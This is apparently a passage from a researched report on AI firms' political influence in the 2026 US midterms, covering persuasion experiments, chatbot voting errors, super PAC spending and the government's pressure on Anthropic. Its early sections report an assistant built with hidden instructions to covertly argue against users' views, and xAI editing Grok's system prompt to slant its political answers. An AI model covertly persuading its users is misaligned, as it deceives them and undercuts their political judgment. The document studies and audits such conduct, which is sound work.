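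A persuader doesn't need a frontier model either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model from Meta write at least a dozen versions of each reply, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political campaign or a foreign government could do the same, but it would have to get people to talk to its chatbot, while ChatGPT already has users. Those users mostly come for other things, though, such as help with a spreadsheet, and the experiments don't show how easily a company could persuade them.

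### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment on covert persuasion by an AI assistant. They built an assistant, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant over the same period, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

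The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by one point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

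Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity can't explain all of it, however. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a participant's chance of hearing the argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from people who heard it, their average shift was

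0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

or about a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. A remark in passing seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

This is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly persuade a country by editing its chatbot's instructions. It doesn't settle what a more determined company could do. The researchers kept their assistant restrained so that users wouldn't become suspicious, and they changed only its instructions, without retraining the model to persuade. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to move. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election, though it would be limited by how many voters used the assistant. If a one-point shift among users were real and a quarter of voters used the assistant, the electorate would move by a quarter of a point.

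Timing may matter more than any of these limits. In a side test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant, which they instructed to speak well of it to some participants. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers thus have more effect once people are already talking about the subject, and people talk about politics more as an election approaches. In Anthropic's September sample, about 25 of 250,000 conversations (0.01%) included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. By Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in contests such as judicial races and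 ballot measures, where many voters know little about the choices. The field experiment ended on 1 October, before most of that rise.

### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also affect an election by accident, if it gives a voter the wrong deadline. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good, an organization Gardner founded, commissioned the test. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was about 33% for Claude,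 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested six models in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. The models would probably score higher nationwide, because the researchers picked ten states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

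Results were worse in Spanish in both tests. In June, the share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Such mistakes do not fit well with the theory that companies are steering voters. Many are old dates or missing steps, with no evident partisan slant. All six models in the June test rejected most of the false claims about elections that the researchers gave them, and none endorsed more than 4%. The models' citations do bear on corporate power, because only Meta's model tended to cite social media, and it mostly cited Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. But those citations did not make its answers clearly better or worse, and Grok never cited Musk's network X.

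Companies do choose sources deliberately. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website, which the center considers the best source, less than half the time. For the midterms, OpenAI arranged to show voting information from the group Democracy Works and live vote counts from The Associated Press, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Both arrangements probably improve the answers, but they also mean that one company picks which organizations a very large number of voters hear from.

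### How xAI changed Grok's politics

Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and offers on X, shows that a firm can deliberately change its model's political answers. Like other assistants, Grok has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer gives the model before every conversation. The developer can change these instructions quickly and cheaply because the model needs no retraining. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

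Anecdotes like this prove little, since chatbots' answers vary anyway. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better test by the New York Times. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research center at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. Because the questions stayed the same, the reporters could trace differences in the answers to the prompts. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

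xAI almost certainly meant to change Grok's politics. Musk had complained in public that Grok was too "woke" and wrote that he was working on it, and some of the changes followed his complaints. But Grok moved left on social issues, which suggests that he had only rough control over the result.

Other episodes are harder to interpret. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In July, users who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion found that it searched for Musk's opinion. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI treated this as a fault and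 changed the prompt. If the explanation is right, a model's answers can lean toward its owner's views without anyone instructing it to favor them.

None of this shows that Grok changed anyone's mind. The Times measured the chatbot's answers, not its users' opinions, and people may be less persuaded by a slant they notice. Nor is every political choice by a laboratory manipulation, because laboratories can't avoid making such choices, and the same voter will get different answers under different policies. Metaxa and Engler point out that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" and OpenAI for "objectivity", while Google at first restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections.

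### Whether users can go elsewhere

Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can open ChatGPT or Claude within a minute. Memory makes switching less convenient, since a new assistant knows nothing about the user at first. Velez and colleagues got around this when recruiting people for their own platform by asking participants to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" that passed their preferences on to the new one. Leaving a social network is harder, because a person's friends would have to leave too.

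It is less clear whether people would stop using an assistant over a political slant. Participants who got the hidden persuasion rated the assistant as more biased and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, but the differences were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation. They trusted it about as much as the control group did. They also sent about as many messages, but this is weak evidence because the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

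Competition also protects users only if the alternatives differ. Assistants' answers on voting rules clearly differ, so a user could catch many errors by asking a second assistant. A second assistant would help less against a bias that all the leading models share. Metaxa and Engler cite evidence that models tend to reflect the ideology of the places and languages in which their developers work, and most of the assistants that Americans use come from American companies. Switching apps also doesn't change the AI summary at the top of a search page.

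### What outsiders can't see

The firms' advantage is greatest in what they know about their own models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, only its staff and the partners they invited could study what was then the most capable model in the world. Governments get some access to new models before release, but most researchers and customers have to wait.

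Releasing a model closes only part of the gap between what the company knows and what the public knows. The company can adjust the model without announcing it, and according to Metaxa and Engler, companies don't consistently disclose changes to their system prompts. There is also no public archive of chatbot answers. A scholar can look up how a newspaper covered the last election, but can't go back and check what answers undecided voters were getting from ChatGPT last October.

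In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. The version from March 2025 moved opinion 3.5 points more than the one from August 2024. They estimate that this is more than a developer would gain from using a hundred times as much compute to train a model. The difference must come from how OpenAI trained the model after its basic training, and the company does not publish that process in detail. The researchers couldn't say what exactly had caused the difference or whether OpenAI knew about it.

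Regular testing by outsiders can supply some of the missing information. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that sends chatbots the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know the reason, which might have been a policy decision or something more mundane, but OpenAI could look it up.

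How well outsiders can do this work depends partly on the companies. Meta offers no developer access comparable to its rivals', so de la Fuente and colleagues had to type their questions into its chatbot by hand. Companies' scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, have fallen meaningfully. xAI has posted changes to Grok's system prompt online, which makes tests like the one by the Times easier. A company that shifted its model's politics through retraining would leave much less for outsiders to find, so the lack of equally clear cases at other firms is only weak evidence that there are none.

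Velez and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's words, so auditors who keep asking the same questions should be able to catch it. That works best when everyone gets roughly the same answers. As chatbots use memory to personalize their answers, an auditor using an account with no history will see less of what other people are told, and the company will have the fullest record of those conversations on its own servers.

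## Political power: money, access and dependence

An AI company can change its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but changing a law requires legislators or officials to act. The large AI firms have many ways to persuade them, including campaign money, lobbyists and products that the government wants. These are political resources, while political power appears in results, such as a bill that dies or a regulator that holds back because of something the company did. A company that spends $10 million against a bill that was going to fail anyway has not affected the outcome, and one that spends nothing may still get its way if legislators fear it.

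### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Two networks of super PACs have dominated spending on AI policy in federal elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that would preempt state laws. Public First, which former members of Congress from both parties help lead, started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a campaign finance tracker run by the writer Molly White, each network has a lead committee, an arm that backs Democrats, an arm that backs Republicans and an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

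Most of Leading the Future's money comes from a few rich individuals with a stake in AI, which is a little different from an AI firm spending its own money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts $75.1 million in contributions from the AI industry to the lead committee, so the two men supplied about two-thirds of it. Their firm invests in OpenAI but doesn't build frontier models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

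The network says it has raised much more than its filings show. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. The difference may be pledges or money that went to its nonprofit, Build American AI, but outsiders can't tell which.

Anthropic is the main funder of the Public First network, and it gives as a company. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million contribution to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Yet Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the network's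 Democratic arm in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both reports can be true if other donors supplied that money, or if the condition covers only some of Anthropic's gifts. The filings list the nonprofit as the source and don't identify the original donors.

The three Public First super PACs received about $24 million from the industry, a third of what Leading the Future got, according to Citation Needed's tally. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports. That is a lot for an industry's first attempt but small by the standards of American elections. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $500 million on Ohio's Senate race alone, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026).

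Super PACs that specialize in AI account for only part of the industry's giving. Citation Needed traces more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients, including $42 million to committees supporting President Trump. This total must leave out most of what Elon Musk gave, because he alone contributed $474 million. No donor other than self-funded candidates had ever given so much in one election cycle, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Tests What Nearly Half a Billion Dollars Can Buy* (2026). Whether Musk's contributions count as AI money is a matter of judgment, because his company SpaceX owns xAI but also launches rockets, and he has political interests that have little to do with either.

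### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the Democratic primary effectively decides who represents it. The seat was open in 2026 because Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former employee of the data analysis company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

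A month later, Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* describes this as payback for the law. An early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Groups that favor regulation then bought ads, mailers and text messages supporting him, and a local primary became the country's most prominent fight over AI.

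| Outside group | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Anthropic | Elect Bores | $12–15 million | Politico; Stan |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | Elect Bores | Nearly $2 million before primary day | Michigan Public |
| Leading the Future network | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Defeat Bores | Over $8.1 million | Stan |
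| Super PAC for Micah Lasher | Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Elect Lasher | $10 million | Campbell and Wuthmann |

Accounts of the pro-Bores spending differ, partly because some reporters count only the two big networks. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Adding smaller groups brings the total on his side to about $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). All outside spending came to more than $39 million. The only more expensive House primary on record took place in Kentucky the same year (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*).

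On 23 June, Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future opposed Bores, but Lasher, who beat him, also supports the law. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that the network might have done better to back Bores, since Lasher also supports a moratorium on data centers. The network's $8 million probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favorite and had Bloomberg's $10 million behind him. He had once worked for Nadler, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes him as Nadler's chosen successor. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the ads seemed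 mainly to have made Bores better known.

The result is a clearer failure for Public First, whose side outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and lost. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". But Leading the Future didn't celebrate either, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. If accurate, this is better evidence than either side's public remarks, because organizations tend to repeat tactics they think have worked.

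### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Both networks did well in other races. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These figures come from an article on the office website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

A high win rate can mean that a super PAC is good at changing results, or that it is good at predicting them. Suppose one backs 20 candidates. Eighteen are incumbents in safe seats, and it spends $100,000 on ads for each. The other two are in close races, and it spends $4 million on each of those. All 18 incumbents win and the other two candidates lose. The super PAC can then advertise a win rate of

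18 ÷ 20 = 90%,

although $8 million of its $9.8 million, or 82%, went to losers. The 18 victories are hardly evidence of influence either. If an incumbent had a 98% chance of winning without the ads and 98.5% with them, the super PAC raised her chances by half a percentage point and took credit for a whole seat.

Leading the Future copied the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman cited a success rate of roughly 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, where coin flips would have picked about nine winners. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

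Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Days before the vote, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Supporting a sure winner can still benefit a donor, because the member will vote on AI bills for at least two years and may take the donor's calls. It is a way to buy goodwill from people who already have power, but it doesn't show that the industry can decide who gets elected.

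### The November election

On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress. By the next morning, 12 of the competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money had been decided, and the candidates they favored had lost nine of them. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted $74.7 million of the PACs' money on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

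Crypto groups supplied most of the money on both sides, so those totals are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. These groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The AI spending that White lists race by race, some of it from the primaries, adds up to about $7 million for losers and just under $2 million for winners, excluding one race with AI money on both sides. So most of the AI money in close races did back losers, but the amounts were small.

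More than half of that $7 million went to one race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won. All of the AI money on the winning side came from groups that want stricter rules. In Colorado's 8th district, for example, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of an early state law on AI.

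The midterm results don't by themselves show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Republicans did badly nearly everywhere, and the largest sums of AI money spent on losing candidates went to Republicans. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favorable to AI. This suggests a link, but testing it requires knowing the share of all House Republicans with such records. If that share was also 87%, AI's supporters lost no more often than their colleagues did. Ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of public hostility. Voters rejected the centers in 40 of 41 measures on the same day, according to Stan.

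Musk's money did no better in Texas, where he spent the most. He put in around $200 million, and the Republican candidate for the Senate, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico by 10 points. Talarico used the spending in his own ad, in which he stood in front of a wall of televisions all playing attack ads Musk had paid for. Logan Phillips, who runs an election forecasting site, told Gioino that his model has long treated outside spending as a poor predictor of results. Donations from ordinary people predict results much better, probably because they measure enthusiasm as well as paying for ads.

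### What money can buy without winning

Several people who follow these networks think election results are the wrong measure of their influence. In Rogelberg's account, Kovacevich describes the spending partly as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that the industry will attack anyone who regulates it without its input, and Public First promises to support those who do. If a legislator quietly drops a bill after seeing what happened to a colleague, neither the election filings nor a count of wins and losses will show that influence.

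Leading the Future had Fairshake in mind as a precedent. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 and claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat, and in 2025 Congress passed a law favorable to parts of the crypto industry. This sequence fits the theory of deterrence, though many members already supported the bill. The same theory implies that a threat deters less after it fails publicly. Brown is back in the Senate, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future had left the New York race as "not a particularly imposing force". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

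Both networks' ads largely avoided the subject of AI, according to Axios' *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). This suggests that the networks don't expect their cause to win votes. For example, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an ad in Texas for Chris Gober, a House candidate, that praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and alluded to AI only by mentioning technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Such ads don't tell voters what the sponsor wants, so a candidate who wins with their help gains no mandate on AI policy. But the candidate knows who paid for the ads and may feel obliged to the sponsor.

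Money can also change what politicians talk about. Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) that this matters more than helping any one candidate win, and that Musk's donations let him steer the Republican Party. That is plausible when a party depends on a donor. The AI super PACs' spending in 2026 partly had the opposite effect, since Andrews and Talarico both made their opponents' backers a campaign issue.

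Lobbying attracts less attention than election spending and continues between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on it in 2025, according to figures from the campaign finance group Issue One, reported by Michigan Public. Not all of that went toward AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on subjects such as antitrust and privacy. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. Meta and Alphabet alone planned up to $350 billion in capital spending for 2026, almost 7,000 times the four companies' combined lobbying total, so they could multiply their lobbying many times over with little effect on their budgets.

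Lobbyists are most likely to succeed on questions that few voters follow. In a June survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. By November, data centers were among the most discussed topics of the campaign. The wording of a liability clause in an AI bill will probably never get that much attention, even though lobbyists can achieve a lot by changing it.

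### Access to the White House

Congress has not passed the national AI law the industry wants. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws, and later attempts to block them have stalled. The industry has had more success with the president, who adopted its main complaint in an executive order against state AI laws, though the order can't preempt those laws.

People move between the government and the companies. Ball went from advising the White House on AI to working at OpenAI, and Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. Musk had led the government's efforts to cut spending. Such moves give a company people who know how officials think and whom to call, but they don't prove that the company gets what it asks for. The government also gains from hiring people who understand AI.

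On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

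The accord shows that six companies can settle the terms of their own oversight directly with the president. Smaller developers, state governments and the public don't have that opportunity, and a company that falls short of a voluntary commitment doesn't face the penalties a statute could impose. But the companies also agreed to audits that no federal law required. Whether they wrote the rules or accepted them under pressure depends on what would have happened if one had refused, and by September they had some evidence of that.

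### Export controls against Anthropic

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict which technology may leave the country or reach foreign nationals. Any user of an online model may be a foreign national, so a company can't easily comply while keeping the model open to the public. This is probably why a rule about exports also took the models off the American market. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release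 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the law and national security publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. It argues that a company isn't free to refuse a voluntary review if the government can remove its product when it declines or when officials dislike what they find. Without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a formal system would have, companies have to guess what officials will accept. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

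The order is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI firms always get their way. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world, a large political budget and customers throughout the economy, and none of that prevented it. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at about $45 billion a year in May, or some $123 million a day. If the withdrawal cost it a tenth of that for 19 days, it lost around $230 million, more than eleven times its $20 million gift to Public First Action. The real loss could be much smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models.

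However, the check on Anthropic came from the executive branch, which acted with wide discretion and little public explanation, and Congress hadn't voted on the system. The episode therefore doesn't show that power over AI is widely shared. A government that can halt one company's products while letting a rival's through could use that power to protect the public, or to reward companies that support the president. Anthropic's restored models are evidence that the government's power has limits too, but it is unclear whether the company changed its product, changed officials' minds or made some other concession.

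### What the firms and the government need from each other

The government had reasons not to keep those models off the market for long. The armed forces already use AI in combat, and a military that has built a company's model into its systems can't replace it quickly. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

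Supplying the military doesn't give a company control over how the military uses its product. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Asked in June about the strike, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

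Officials also have an economic reason for caution. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and AI investment helped push the government's estimate up to that level, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI companies also account for most of the stock market's gains in recent years, Michigan Public reports. A president who slowed the data center boom might be blamed for lost jobs and shrinking retirement accounts, and that risk protects the companies without their having to lobby.

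AI companies depend on the government, too. Hard Reset, a publication critical of the technology industry, argues that the AI boom would be impossible without the government, despite the libertarian views of many AI leaders. It points to exclusive deals for federal land and contracts, which it thinks keep power among a few companies at the expense of smaller ones. Data centers also need permits and connections to the power grid, and Nvidia needs export licenses to sell its best chips in China.

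The largest laboratories' relationship with the government matters more to them than the money from defense contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. A laboratory could afford to lose such a contract, but it would struggle to survive a lasting ban on selling its newest models.

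The Defense Department and the AI laboratories need each other, but the department can more easily do without any one laboratory. It has four under contract and can turn to another if one refuses a request, even if the change takes months, while an American laboratory has only one federal government to deal with. This gives the government an advantage as long as the companies compete. If all four refused the same request, the department would have much less bargaining power.

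### Whether the firms form one bloc

AI companies are clearly divided over the regulation of frontier models. Anthropic and the Brockmans funded opposing sides in a Manhattan election, and the companies' interests also differ. A slow Congress benefits Leading the Future, as Rogelberg notes, while a growing collection of state laws benefits Anthropic and Public First. There is division within the companies too. Axios found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC, while OpenAI's president was financing its rival.

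The split doesn't follow party lines either. By early July, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores. Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Neither network wants its position on AI to become identified with one party, since it will need votes from both to get anything through the Senate.

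The two sides have also moved closer together since the super PACs started. Politico reported that by June, OpenAI was distancing itself from Leading the Future, supporting stronger state safety laws and backing mandatory federal reviews of the most capable models. Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that the rules Anthropic favors would benefit its business. That could be true even if the rules also made AI safer, because a large laboratory can absorb compliance costs more easily than a start-up.

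Companies that disagree about safety rules may still want many of the same things. They all need data centers and the electricity to run them, and the six that accepted auditors in December include both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two networks are arguing about how strictly to regulate frontier models and which level of government should do it, not about whether a few companies should own so much of the industry.

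Politicians can use the industry's division to find support against part of it. When one network attacked Bores, others spent more than twice as much defending him. Candidates who want more regulation than either network supports have fewer wealthy backers. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. A conservative AI group spent just over $1 million backing his opponent, but El-Sayed won. He had the support of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, which had nearly $400,000 in the bank at midyear.

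## Whether the concentration is without precedent

Large companies spent money on American elections long before the first AI super PAC, and some held far larger shares of their markets than most AI firms do. Any test of Hawley's phrase "without precedent in the American experience" therefore has to compare AI firms with Standard Oil, the Morgan bank, AT&T and the railroads.

### The Economist's ranking of tycoons

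In the April 2026 article that named AI's five leading men, The Economist compared them with the tycoons behind earlier technologies. It examined 11 technological waves in America over the past 150 years, and for each one it picked the five people who had done most to control, distribute and popularize the technology. It scored each person on personal wealth, on the peak revenue, employment and market value of their companies, and on a subjective judgment of how firmly they controlled those companies. It scaled the figures to the economy or population of the time, so that 100,000 employees counted for more in 1925 than they would now. Data on many of the earlier tycoons are poor, partly because owners often disguised their fortunes, and The Economist calls the results its best estimate.

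Henry Ford ranked first, Jeff Bezos fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all ranked in the bottom half. Even the high rankings are weak evidence about AI, because Musk owes his mostly to cars and rockets and Zuckerberg owes his to social media.

Ford outranked the richer Rockefeller because he had an enormous workforce and answered to nobody. In 1925 his company employed about 0.15% of the American population, and his family had owned all of it since 1919. The heads of the AI laboratories need few employees, and they do answer to others. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has bosses at Google. Amodei's score for control might be higher now, because the share structure that Anthropic filed in October gives its seven founders joint control of most votes. The laboratories are also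 young. Ford Motor made a profit of about $1 billion in today's money in 1913, ten years after its founding, whereas OpenAI had yet to make a profit at the same age.

The Economist's five measures all concern business and don't cover influence over politics or over what people know, so the ranking bears mainly on the first part of Hawley's claim. It also ranks people, while his sentence is about companies. Amazon employs over a million Americans, about 0.3% of the population, which is twice Ford's share in 1925. Bezos still ranks below Henry Ford, presumably because he owns only a minority of Amazon. Jensen Huang isn't among the five people The Economist chose for AI, although his company, Nvidia, dominates AI chips.

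The ranking favors dead figures because it compares their careers at their height with careers still under way. By June, two months after the ranking appeared, SpaceX had gone public and Fortune (2026) put Musk's empire at $2.4 trillion. By wealth alone, he has probably passed everyone in American history. Mother Jones (2026) gives his net worth as $830 billion, or about 2.6% of US GDP. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, reached around 1.5% at his peak. But much of Musk's fortune rests on investors' expectations of future profits, and a fall in share prices could erase a large part of it.

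### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019). One firm with a 90% share is enough to put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration above 8,000. Nvidia reaches 90% only on the highest estimate of its share, and ChatGPT comes near it only if OpenAI is right about how much time people spend in AI apps. The largest cloud computing provider has 26% of its market.

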